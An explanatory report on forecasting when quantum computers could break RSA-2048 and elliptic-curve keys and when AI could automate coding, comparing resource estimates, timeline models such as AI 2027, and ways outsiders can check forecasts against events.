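A resource estimate starts from an algorithm and a few assumptions about hardware: how often an operation goes wrong, how long a round of error correction takes, how fast the control electronics react and which qubits can interact.

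### From an algorithm to a machine

One run of Gidney's algorithm takes about 12 hours and occupies up to 1,600 logical qubits, including idle workspace. With a round of error correction every microsecond, there are 6.9 × 10¹³ opportunities for a logical qubit to fail. Gidney therefore aims for one failure per 10¹⁵ opportunities, which gives the run a 93% chance of finishing without an error.

He assumes that physical qubits make one error per thousand operations. A logical qubit in active use then requires 1,352 physical qubits to reach the target. Idle logical qubits can be stored more densely, using 430 physical qubits each.

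| Part of the machine | Logical qubits | Physical qubits for each | Physical qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 1,280 | 430 | 550,400 |
| Active qubits | 131 | 1,352 | 177,112 |
| Workspace | 126 | 1,352 | 170,352 |
| Total | 1,537 | | 897,864 |

Breaking one key takes about 9.2 error-free runs on average. Each run takes 12.07 hours and 7% of runs are lost to errors, so the total is 4.96 days. Gidney rounds the time up to a week and the number of qubits up to a million.

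With the parameter values Gidney gives, his formula for the active qubits comes to 152, not the printed 131. The missing 21 would occupy about 28,000 physical qubits and bring the total to 926,000, which is still within the rounded figure.

### How the RSA-2048 figure fell

Gidney and Ekerå list earlier estimates of 6.5 billion physical qubits in 2009, a billion in 2012 and 170 million early in 2019. Their own estimate, later that year, was 20 million. They warn readers to check each paper's assumptions. The machine in the 2009 estimate, for example, would have a cycle time of 49 microseconds and run for 410 days.

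The 2019 and 2025 papers use the same hardware assumptions, so their estimates can be compared directly. The estimated number of physical qubits fell about 22-fold. The newer algorithm needs 4.4 times fewer logical qubits, and each logical qubit needs on average about five times fewer physical qubits, because of the denser storage and a more compact way to prepare the special quantum states that Toffoli gates consume.

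Part of the saving in qubits came from running for longer. The fastest 2019 design took about seven and a half hours, and the 2025 design takes 16 times as long. The number of qubits multiplied by the running time in days fell by only about a quarter, from 5.9 million to 4.5 million.

But Gidney and Ekerå also estimated that a slower version of their machine would take six days and still need 16 million qubits. An attacker with a week therefore needs 18 times fewer qubits than in 2019, but the reduction is much smaller for a faster attack. Ten of the 2025 machines could split the separate runs between them and finish in about half a day, but they would have nine million qubits in total.

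### The 2026 estimates

Gidney wrote that he saw no way to cut the qubit count tenfold again without changing his hardware assumptions. Nine months later, in *The Pinnacle Architecture*, Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026) at the Sydney company Iceberg Quantum cut the estimate tenfold by dropping his assumption that qubits interact only with their neighbours. Longer-range connections permit qLDPC codes, which pack many logical qubits into one block. One of the team's codes stores 16 logical qubits in 1,020 physical ones, or about 64 physical qubits per logical qubit. With Gidney's error rate and cycle time, they estimate that fewer than 100,000 physical qubits could break RSA-2048 in about a month.

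The qubit count depends heavily on cycle time. If each cycle takes a millisecond instead of a microsecond, the same design needs 9.5 million qubits to finish in a month. Webster and colleagues leave a fast enough decoder to future work. They simulated logical operations only on their smaller codes and extrapolated to the larger code needed to break RSA-2048 at this error rate.

In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) doubt that the smaller machine would be easier to build. Each of its qubits would need links to ten others, compared with four on a grid, and a flat chip can't provide ten. They consider half a million qubits on a flat grid more feasible for breaking elliptic-curve keys. Most of them, including Gidney, work at Google, whose processors use the flat grid.

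Their estimate is for the 256-bit elliptic-curve keys that protect Bitcoin, so its difference from the RSA figures doesn't show further progress. Breaking such a key takes about 1,200 logical qubits, slightly fewer than RSA-2048, but only 90 million Toffoli gates instead of 6.5 billion. At 15 microseconds a gate, the attack takes about 23 minutes.

Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026) reached the lowest qubit count in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*. The number in the title is also for breaking an elliptic-curve key. The researchers all hold positions at the company Oratomic. Their qubits are single atoms that lasers hold and move, so distant qubits can interact, but the machine is slow. They assume each cycle takes one millisecond, while cycles in a recent experiment on a smaller system took several milliseconds.

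Their designs for RSA-2048 start at 11,033 qubits. The 13,255-qubit design needs about 133 cycles, or 0.13 seconds, for each Toffoli gate, so running 6.5 billion gates would take about 27 years. (The same calculation for an elliptic-curve key gives 264 days, which matches their published figure.) The 11,033-qubit design would take more than a century.

They also describe a faster machine that could break RSA-2048 in 97 days with about 102,000 qubits. It would have to carry out up to 1,160 Toffoli gates at once, using codes from a paper they have not yet published. They call these estimates preliminary.

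| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Running time | Cycle time | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | 1 microsecond | flat grid |
| Gidney (2025) | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | under a week | 1 microsecond | flat grid |
| Webster and colleagues | RSA-2048 | under 100,000 | about a month | 1 microsecond | longer links |
| Webster and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 9.5 million | a month | 1 millisecond | longer links |
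| Cain and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 102,000 | 97 days | 1 millisecond | movable atoms |
| Cain and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 13,255 | about 27 years | 1 millisecond | movable atoms |
| Cain and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | 26,000 | 10 days | 1 millisecond | movable atoms |
| Cain and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | 9,739 | about 2.5 years | 1 millisecond | movable atoms |
| Babbush and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | under 500,000 | about 20 minutes | 1 microsecond | flat grid |

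All of these estimates assume about one error per thousand operations, except those for the smallest atomic designs, which need a somewhat lower rate. Counts of logical qubits aren't directly comparable with these physical-qubit estimates. For example, Babbush and colleagues cite a design for breaking elliptic-curve keys that uses only 1,100 logical qubits, fewer than their own design. But it needs more than 100 billion Toffoli gates, so it would take far longer and need more physical qubits.

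### Which estimate is the target?

Before choosing a target, a modeller has to decide how long the attack may take. The 102,000-atom machine would take 97 days, which is within Project Eleven's 100-day limit but too slow for Grover and colleagues' limit of one month. Iceberg's smallest design is borderline under the one-month limit. Gidney's 2025 machine would exceed the 24-hour limit in Mosca and Piani's survey by four days unless its owner built ten of them.

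The unit of a target also determines which improvements should lower it. Grover and colleagues set their main target in logical qubits, so only the 4.4-fold reduction in logical qubits, one part of the 2019–2025 fall, would lower it. A modeller who lowers a physical-qubit target to account for a better error-correcting code, and also raises a separate rate of code improvement, counts the same improvement twice.

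A modeller who changes the target also has to revisit the rest of the model. The target of 100,000 qubits is for a machine with long links, so the starting count and growth rate should describe such machines too. Today's count of atoms is also ambiguous. Cain and colleagues report that experimenters have trapped 6,100 atoms in one array but have computed with only about 500. Starting from 500 instead of 6,100 adds 3.6 doubling times to the wait.

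Mothukuri and Parizi report that several companies' roadmaps converge on 100,000 or more physical qubits by the early 2030s. They assume 250 to 1,000 physical qubits per logical qubit, so a machine with 100,000 would have only 100 to 400 logical qubits, far short of the 1,400 needed to break RSA-2048. With Iceberg's codes and long links, the same machine could be just large enough. A roadmap that gives only a number of qubits is therefore little help in estimating when the threat will arrive.

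### A target that moves

Suppose the best machine has 1,000 physical qubits and the number doubles every year. Reaching a million takes ten doublings, or ten years. But the requirement can fall while the hardware grows. If the hardware grows at r e-folds a year and the requirement shrinks at g, they meet after

T = ln(F) / (r + g)

One doubling a year is 0.69 e-folds a year. Using the rounded figures, the requirement fell 20-fold from 2019 to 2025, so g is ln(20) / 6, or 0.5. The wait is then 6.9 / (0.69 + 0.5), or 5.8 years.

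| What happens to the requirement | Years to crossover | Qubits needed by then |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at a million | 10.0 | 1,000,000 |
| It halves once | 9.0 | 500,000 |
| It falls at 0.5 e-folds a year to 100,000, then stops | 6.6 | 100,000 |
| It keeps falling at 0.5 e-folds a year | 5.8 | 55,000 |

The wait in the last row is over four years shorter, on the assumption that somebody will show how to break RSA-2048 with about 55,000 qubits. But the growth rate in this example is for flat-grid machines, and Gidney could not see how to reduce the requirement even to 100,000 qubits on those.

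The rate of 0.5 is also a poor measure of a trend. Gidney's plot of comparable estimates shows none between 2019 and 2025, so the fall happened in one step. A forecaster measuring the rate since mid-2019 would have found zero just before Gidney's paper came out and 0.5 just after. Starting from the early-2019 estimate of 170 million, instead of the 20 million published a few months later, raises the rate to almost 0.9 and cuts the wait to 4.4 years.

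The trend includes the longer running time. If running time also kept growing 16-fold every six years, the attack would take about ten weeks by the time the two lines met. That would exceed Grover and colleagues' one-month limit, so the crossover would not count.

Babbush and colleagues acknowledge that resource estimates cannot keep falling indefinitely. They suggest that RSA estimates may be closer to the limit than elliptic-curve ones, because researchers have worked on them for longer. Cain and colleagues think better codes might halve their smallest counts, but expect much larger reductions to require a more compact algorithm or more accurate qubits.

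Supposed limits have turned out to be wrong before, though. Many researchers assumed that factoring an n-bit number needed at least n logical qubits, or 2,048 for RSA-2048. In 2024, Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher found a method that needs little more than half as many. It required about two trillion Toffoli gates, a number Gidney later cut more than a hundredfold.

Keeping the target fixed is therefore too cautious, but extending the trend line is too bold. In Project Eleven's baseline, the algorithm's requirement falls by 2.5% a year, whereas the logical-qubit count fell by about 22% a year from 2019 to 2025. These improvements arrive in jumps, so any smooth rate misrepresents them. A modeller could instead include a probability of another jump. If the example includes a 40% chance of a tenfold cut within six years that works on the same hardware, there is a 40% chance that the crossover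 comes in 6.6 years and a 60% chance that it comes in ten.

### The AI counterpart

*Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), an influential AI forecast, also estimated both a requirement and when it would be met. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. She then estimated when somebody would be able and willing to pay for that computation, given falling hardware prices, better algorithms and growing budgets.

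Gidney counts the Toffoli gates in a known algorithm, but nobody knew an algorithm for transformative AI, so Cotra estimated the operations required from biological anchors. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest was the computation all nervous systems performed during evolution, about 10⁴¹. Between them were estimates for training a neural network that does about as much computing per second as a brain. She weighted the anchors and arrived at a median date of about 2050.

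In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, partly because the pace of progress had surprised her in places. She had also lowered the requirement to an AI able to automate AI research, and she thought it more likely than before that kinds of training that use less compute would be enough.

Critics had attacked the requirement from the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects advanced AI to be dangerous, argued in 2021 that a brain's use of computation reveals little about what a machine of a different design would need. The spread of the anchors supports him, since the highest is 10¹⁷ times the lowest. Even if effective compute grew 13-fold a year, as in METR's simple model, crossing that gap would take 15 years, and Cotra assumed much slower growth. Her forecast therefore depended heavily on the weights she gave the anchors, and no experiment at the time could have shown which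 weights were right.

Today's models still express the requirement in effective compute, but they estimate the amount from existing AI, using its time horizon, coding uplift or revenue, or the share of research tasks it can already do. New measurements can correct these inputs, which was never possible with an anchor based on evolution. The target is still a guess, but disagreements about it now concern the work of programmers rather than the workings of the brain.

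### Questions for each instrument

Resource estimates can compare attacks by quantum computers that don't exist yet. Babbush and colleagues use theirs to ask whether a thief could forge a Bitcoin payment in the ten minutes or so before the network records it. To break the payer's key in nine minutes, a machine must produce half a million special states a second for the Toffoli gates. A machine with one-microsecond cycles could do this with 25,000 of its qubits, but one with 100-microsecond cycles would need 2.5 million. The first slow machines would therefore probably threaten only keys that had been public for days or longer, a distinction that a model with a single crossover date can't represent.

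Readers can also check an estimate before the quantum computer it describes is built, although this is becoming harder. Babbush and colleagues withheld their circuits to avoid helping attackers, and instead published a zero-knowledge proof that lets others confirm that a circuit of the stated size exists without seeing it. The proof covers the main step of the algorithm but not the conversion to physical qubits.

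A resource estimate includes nothing about the builders, such as how much they will spend or how fast their hardware will improve. Gidney supports retiring vulnerable encryption between 2030 and 2035 because he would rather not have security depend on slow progress, not because he expects a large enough machine by 2030. An organisation that can't replace everything in time has to decide what to protect first, and for that it needs probabilities by year, which only a dated model or a survey provides.

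Some questions need both a scenario model and a resource estimate, such as how much time a company would gain by doubling its RSA keys to 4,096 bits. Gidney's paper puts the requirement at 2,692 logical qubits for the longer keys, compared with 1,399 for 2,048-bit keys, but gives no growth rate. Grover and colleagues have logical qubits growing at 1.1 e-folds a year, but give no figure for the longer keys. Dividing ln(2,692 / 1,399) by 1.1 gives 0.6 years, so the longer keys would delay the crossover by about seven months.

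## What can an outsider check, and what have checks found?

Most people who plan around a timeline did not help build it, but they can still check it by regenerating its dates, tracing where its inputs came from and why they changed, and comparing its predictions with events. Only the comparison with events can show that a model is right, and it takes the longest. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts and of independent validation among the weaknesses of AI forecasting.

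### Regenerating the dates

Grover and colleagues have released the scripts behind their dates for breaking RSA-2048. Their simulation uses random numbers, so they also published the seeds, which reproduce the same random sequence on every run. Anyone who runs the scripts with these seeds should get exactly the published results.

Writing a new program from the published equations is a harder test, because it can reveal steps missing from the published description. Grover and colleagues report an independent reproduction from August 2026 but don't say who did it. It covered 18 dates, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for each of six combinations of encryption method and scenario. Fourteen were within 0.2 years of the published dates, and all 18 were within 0.28 years.

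Grover and colleagues attribute the differences to sampling noise, but a gap of 0.28 years, or more than three months, is much larger than noise should produce. With 40,000 draws, chance should move the median RSA-2048 date by two or three days, and even the most uncertain figure by only a few weeks.

Another likely cause is that the published table comes from a run with quarter-year steps, which can report a crossover up to three months late. All 18 figures end in .0, .2, .5 or .8, the endings of quarter-years rounded to one decimal place. The paper states that the simulation checks for crossovers every tenth of a year, but if it did, the chance of all 18 figures having those endings would be less than one in ten million. The description and the table don't quite match, though a three-month error makes no difference to a planner.

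Even a perfect reproduction would show nothing about when a quantum computer will break RSA-2048. Grover and colleagues chose a weight of 0.92 for hardware progress against RSA-2048. If they had chosen 0.5, the hardware-only date would have been 2035.1 instead of 2032.5, and anyone rerunning the model would have reproduced that date just as closely.

A starker example is one of their charts, which compares the response to the Year 2000 computer bug with the move to post-quantum encryption. An AI model, Claude Fable 5, generated the part of the encryption curves that lies after mid-2026, using government reports and expert projections. A script redraws those curves identically every time, but they are still illustrations, as Grover and colleagues acknowledge.

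### An outsider reads the code

Reading a program closely can reveal more than running it. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), written in June 2025 by a pseudonymous computational physicist, examines the roughly 300 lines of code behind the AI Futures Project's April 2025 model. Lifland, a co-author of the model, checked a draft for factual errors and agreed with some of the critique.

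One of titotal's criticisms was that the arguments for the superexponential curve were conceptually flawed. The choice of curve matters because, with this one, the forecast hardly depends on the measurement of current AI ability it is supposedly based on. Suppose a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten working years, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Starting from 15 minutes, the superexponential curve gets there in 37 months. Starting from one second, a horizon 900 times shorter, it gets there in 42 months, only five months later. With a constant doubling time, the same difference would add 44 months.

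The exponential case was also flawed, because the model sped up progress as AI began to help with research. The doublings therefore got shorter there too, making growth faster than exponential.

Another dispute was about how well the curves should fit the past, and a simple test is to run them backwards. METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, implies that horizons grew about 11-fold in the two years before March 2025. If AI's help with research is left out, the superexponential curve implies 17-fold growth over those two years, and a constant 4.5-month doubling implies 40-fold. The constant rate therefore fits the longer record worse than the more controversial superexponential curve. Defenders of the constant rate can reply that progress had recently sped up, which would make the longer record the wrong comparison.

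In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought that much of the disagreement was about how closely each calculation or graph should match past data, and that titotal was sometimes too strict. This is a fair defence of a curve that forecasters present as their own judgement, but a weaker one if readers take the curve to be a fit to data.

The clearest problem was that the code did not match its description. As *The practical value of flawed models* summarises the critique, simulated AIs reached the top of the RE-Bench research tasks at a significantly different date from the one the fitted curve suggested. The forecasters had also shown the public a different curve from the one in their simulations, so a reader who looked only at the graphs would have been judging a different model. This second mismatch also complicates later scoring, because a prediction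 that is correct according to the code can be wrong according to the graph.

The forecasters replied later in 2025 in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They disagreed with most of the criticisms but accepted that the model had important limitations and "a few outright errors". They reported that fixing everything that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had identified moved the time-horizon method's median date from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's parameters.

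That is a delay of 27 months without any new evidence about AI. Lifland had trusted the other method more and had already released an updated model on 8 June, 11 days before the critique appeared. According to titotal, the update dealt with some of the objections but not most. In December 2025 the group replaced the model altogether.

The forecasters also defended publishing an imperfect model, arguing that intuition plus a model is better than intuition alone. The critique supports part of that argument, since critics could not have checked an unexplained guess of 2027 for coding errors. But readers had been using the August 2027 date for months before anyone outside the group published the corrections.

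Sarma and colleagues recommend that universities, governments and civil society groups routinely test the assumptions of influential forecasts, as they do for climate and economic models. A volunteer reviewed the AI 2027 model in their spare time.

### Tracing the inputs

A program can work exactly as its authors describe and still use a badly chosen number. To judge the numbers, an outsider needs to know where each one came from, who chose it, whether that person had already seen the forecast date it produced, and what has changed since the last version.

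| Question | Grover and colleagues | Project Eleven | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can others rerun it? | Yes, with released scripts and seeds | Partly, from the published inputs | Yes, outsiders have examined the code and varied the parameters |
| Where do the inputs come from? | Roadmaps and experiments for the engineering channels, judgement for the couplings | Yearly growth rates for each scenario, with some starting values far from experiment | Data for some parameters, intuitive guesses for others |
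| Who chose them? | The authors, all with ties to EnQuanta | The company | Named forecasters, each with separate values |
| Had they seen the results? | They calibrated their two models to agree | They raised one input after seeing that it made the error-correcting codes too large | They say they tried not to look |
| Can readers follow the changes? | The paper names the dates it withdrew | The report explains the raised input | Updates give old and new medians, but not always the effect of each change |
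| Who gains from an early date? | EnQuanta sells quantum-resistant encryption | The company sells post-quantum tools for blockchains | A nonprofit, with a reputation tied to its forecasts |

Tracing the inputs shows that Grover and colleagues define the channel that sets their RSA-2048 date in two different ways. When they introduce its acceleration factor, the channel is the number of physical qubits, and AI helps by improving fabrication, layout and calibration. When they calculate its growth rate, they use the number of logical qubits, which also grows when error-correcting codes improve. The model counts those improvements in a separate channel. A reader can't tell whether an acceleration factor of 1.3 means 30% faster manufacturing or 30% faster growth in usable qubits.

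The withdrawn dates for SLH-DSA and AES-256 are another example. These dates assumed that advanced AI would find a new kind of attack, and Grover and colleagues now acknowledge that no concrete mechanism produced the dates. They withdrew them by setting the software coupling of both methods to zero. The AES-256 dates remain in an appendix as a stress test.

The revision helpfully explains what was withdrawn and why, but it is incomplete. A table comparing the model with other forecasts still lists "hash-based, and symmetric scenarios" (the categories that include SLH-DSA and AES-256) within a range of 2032 to 2046. The sensitivity analysis still describes how much later the hash-based dates would be if AI-assisted attacks were weaker, although the main model no longer includes any hash-based dates.

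The equations also still contain small hardware couplings, 0.03 for SLH-DSA and 0.02 for AES-256. An attack becomes feasible when the coupling multiplied by the hardware driver reaches 3.585. The driver reaches the level required for SLH-DSA (119.5) in 2049 and for AES-256 (179) in late 2051. The paper reports no date for either method because the calculation stops in 2046. Running the same equations for six more years would bring dates back, again not based on any known attack. Setting both hardware couplings to zero would have removed the dates entirely.

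Whether the modellers had seen the results matters because small adjustments compound. Suppose a model's waiting time is proportional to five uncertain quantities, and the modeller sets each 10% lower than an impartial judge would. None of the five choices looks unreasonable, but together they reduce a ten-year wait to 5.9 years (10 × 0.9⁵). The modeller may do this without noticing, just by no longer questioning the inputs once the date looks right.

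An outsider cannot check the AI Futures forecasters' claim that they tried not to look at the resulting dates while setting their August 2026 parameters. They could make the claim checkable by publishing their chosen values before anyone runs the model, then listing every later change. They could still correct a value late, but readers could see which way the correction moved the date.

Financial interests are easier to verify. They don't show that a forecast date is wrong, but they are a reason to look hardest at the choices that make it earlier. One such choice in Project Eleven's model is the raised suppression factor. The AI Futures Project has no product to sell, but its forecasters became well known for predicting that AI would advance very quickly, and evidence that it won't would hurt their reputations somewhat.

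### Comparing predictions with events

The event each model predicts has not happened yet. No quantum computer has broken RSA-2048, and the AI forecasters still place full automation of coding in the future. For now, outsiders can only test the trends that lead to those events.

Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, tested how well METR's time-horizon trend predicted the horizons of later models. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon for leading AI models released before February 2025, then extended it to the leading models released later. All eight later models had longer horizons than the line predicted, and the median model's horizon was 3.6 times the prediction.

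A factor of 3.6 is 1.85 doublings. If horizons double every seven months, as in METR's original trend, the median model arrived about 13 months earlier than expected from extending that trend.

The eight results are not independent confirmations, because a single rise in the growth rate in early 2025 would put every later model above the old trend line. Malo and colleagues caution that the choice of models, changes in the mix of tasks and errors in the benchmark may have affected the result. The test shows that progress on METR's tasks was faster than the old trend, but not whether the new pace will last.

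The same measurements can test the April 2025 model that titotal criticised. That model started from a 15-minute horizon at an 80% success rate in March 2025. Malo and colleagues give an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for the leading AI system of April 2026, 13 months later. The table compares that figure with the model's three growth curves and METR's original trend, leaving out AI's help with research.

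| Growth from a 15-minute horizon in March 2025 | Horizon in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| One doubling every seven months | 0.9 hours |
| First doubling 4.5 months, each later one 10% longer | 1.6 hours |
| Every doubling 4.5 months | 1.9 hours |
| First doubling 4.5 months, each later one 10% shorter | 2.4 hours |
| Measured | 3.1 hours |

Horizons have so far grown faster than METR's long-run trend, as the forecasters assumed, and if anything faster than their fastest curve. That doesn't make the faulty code correct, and the comparison is rough because METR changed its set of tasks between the two measurements.

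The table can't show whether growth is superexponential either. After 13 months, the slowest and fastest of the model's three curves differ by a factor of only 1.5, and METR's estimate for a single AI can easily be off by more than that. Yet with a ten-year requirement, the same curves lead to dates 11 years apart.

Malo and colleagues also extended the trend forward, which gives outsiders predicted dates to check. If growth continues at its pace since 2023, then in about December 2026 AI would reach a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, and in about September 2027 on tasks that take a working month. The slower trend since 2019 puts these dates at November 2027 and November 2028. Their range for the working-month date on the faster trend, April 2027 to February 2028, is too narrow because it reflects only which AI models happen to be in the data and leaves out uncertainty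 about METR's tasks.

### What resolved forecasts show about experts

Expert forecasts have a longer record. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters predicted developments in several fields, and some of the questions have since resolved. The specialists gave an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters a 2.3% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

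The participants also underestimated AI's scores in three benchmark questions due to resolve in mid-2025. The specialists had given the actual results probabilities of 21% to 44%, and the superforecasters 7% to 20%. An event given a 20% chance should happen a fifth of the time, so one such surprise proves little. Four misses in the same direction are more worrying, though all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models.

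FRI wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results similarly suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to suspect that experts' dates for artificial general intelligence are too late, but it doesn't show by how much. An expert can underestimate progress on maths problems and still be right that automating management or medicine will take decades.

### A quantum forecast from 2020

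In the quantum case, outsiders can check an older forecast, Sevilla and Riedel's 2020 extrapolation of qubit counts and error rates. They gave less than a 5% chance that superconducting machines would demonstrate fault-tolerant computing (reliable calculation on error-corrected qubits) before 2026, and less than a 5% chance that a machine able to break RSA-2048 would exist before 2039. They considered their assumptions generally optimistic because those assumptions required exponential progress to continue.

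The first deadline has passed, and whether the forecast held depends on what counts as a proof of concept. Google's superconducting processor has stored a logical qubit whose error rate fell as the code grew. If showing that error correction works is enough, something that Sevilla and Riedel considered very unlikely has happened. If a proof of concept has to run useful calculations, their forecast held, because at Google's error rate of 0.143% per cycle a logical qubit would typically fail within about 700 cycles. The stricter reading seems closer to what they meant, but a more exact question would have made the forecast easier to judge.

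The forecast for RSA-2048 cannot be checked yet, but the estimated number of qubits required has fallen 20-fold since it was made. If qubit counts double every year, that reduction would move a date of 2039 forward by 4.3 years, to late 2034. The extrapolation also covered only superconducting machines, while some of the smallest recent designs use atoms.

Even so, the 2020 extrapolation conflicts with Grover and colleagues' hardware-only simulation, in which every run breaks RSA-2048 before 2038. At most one of the two forecasts can prove accurate. If no machine can break RSA-2048 in 2038, the simulation will have given a 100% probability to something that didn't happen. If one arrives in 2033, the extrapolation will have given that outcome a probability of less than 5%.

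An outsider can test only part of Grover and colleagues' work before then. Their channel model predicts quantities that laboratories report, such as the number of logical qubits and the delay in decoding errors. Their capability model, which produces the charts and the probabilities, predicts an attack time on a notional scale, so no experiment in 2029 could show whether that time had fallen as predicted.

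They also treat the fall in the estimated requirement as a past trend that the model matches. But the model takes its target from the lower estimate, so the match isn't a successful prediction.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Before they can check their dates against events, modellers often point out that those dates agree with other people's. Grover and colleagues call this concordance validation. It is much weaker than a test against events, partly because modellers whose dates disagree with everyone else's are likely to revise their model before publishing it.

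Suppose an outsider thinks a model has a 50% chance of being sound. If sound models match the published consensus 90% of the time, and unsound ones match it 80% of the time because their authors adjust them to fit, a match raises that chance to only 53%. A correct prediction would raise it from 50% to 80% if sound models get such predictions right 80% of the time and unsound ones 20% of the time.

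Forecasts can also seem to agree when their dates refer to different events. Grover and colleagues write that their dates for breaking RSA-2048 fall on either side of IBM's 2029 target. But that target is a machine with about 200 logical qubits, a seventh of the number their attack needs. Misquoted survey figures can also create a false impression of agreement.

The consensus can also be wrong. A model built in 2022 that gave AI a 5% chance of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 would have fallen between the estimates of FRI's specialists and superforecasters, but AI reached that milestone in time.

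### Scoring a model that keeps changing

Frequent revision makes a forecaster's record hard to judge, even though it is sensible when evidence arrives quickly. In 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its published dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier. If AI automates coding in 2027, the project's supporters can cite the original scenario or the latest update, while its critics can cite the forecasts in between.

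The usual way to score a probability is to square its distance from the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a group publishes four versions of a model, with these chances that an event will happen by the end of 2028:

| Version | Probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Second | 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
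| Third | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Fourth | 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Average | 50% | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Together, the four versions score 0.29 whether or not the event happens, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time, so on average the revisions would have added nothing. If the event happens, a reader who saw only the fourth version would not know this, because that version looks excellent on its own.

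Scoring each version separately avoids this, provided that the group keeps every version available with all its inputs. Forecasting an event two months ahead is easier than forecasting it three years ahead, so it also makes sense to compare versions made the same length of time before the event, or to weight each version by how long it remained the group's current forecast.

Scoring four versions against one event still gives only one outcome, so a lucky group can look the same as a skilful one. Intermediate predictions give more outcomes to check. The comparison of time horizons above checked the April 2025 model this way, using a measurement made a year after its release, although its authors had already replaced it by then. An outsider could do the same for each later version if its authors published what it predicted for the following year, such as the range of coding speedups or logical-qubit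 counts. Grover and colleagues plan to publish each rerun alongside its predecessors, which would make such scoring possible.
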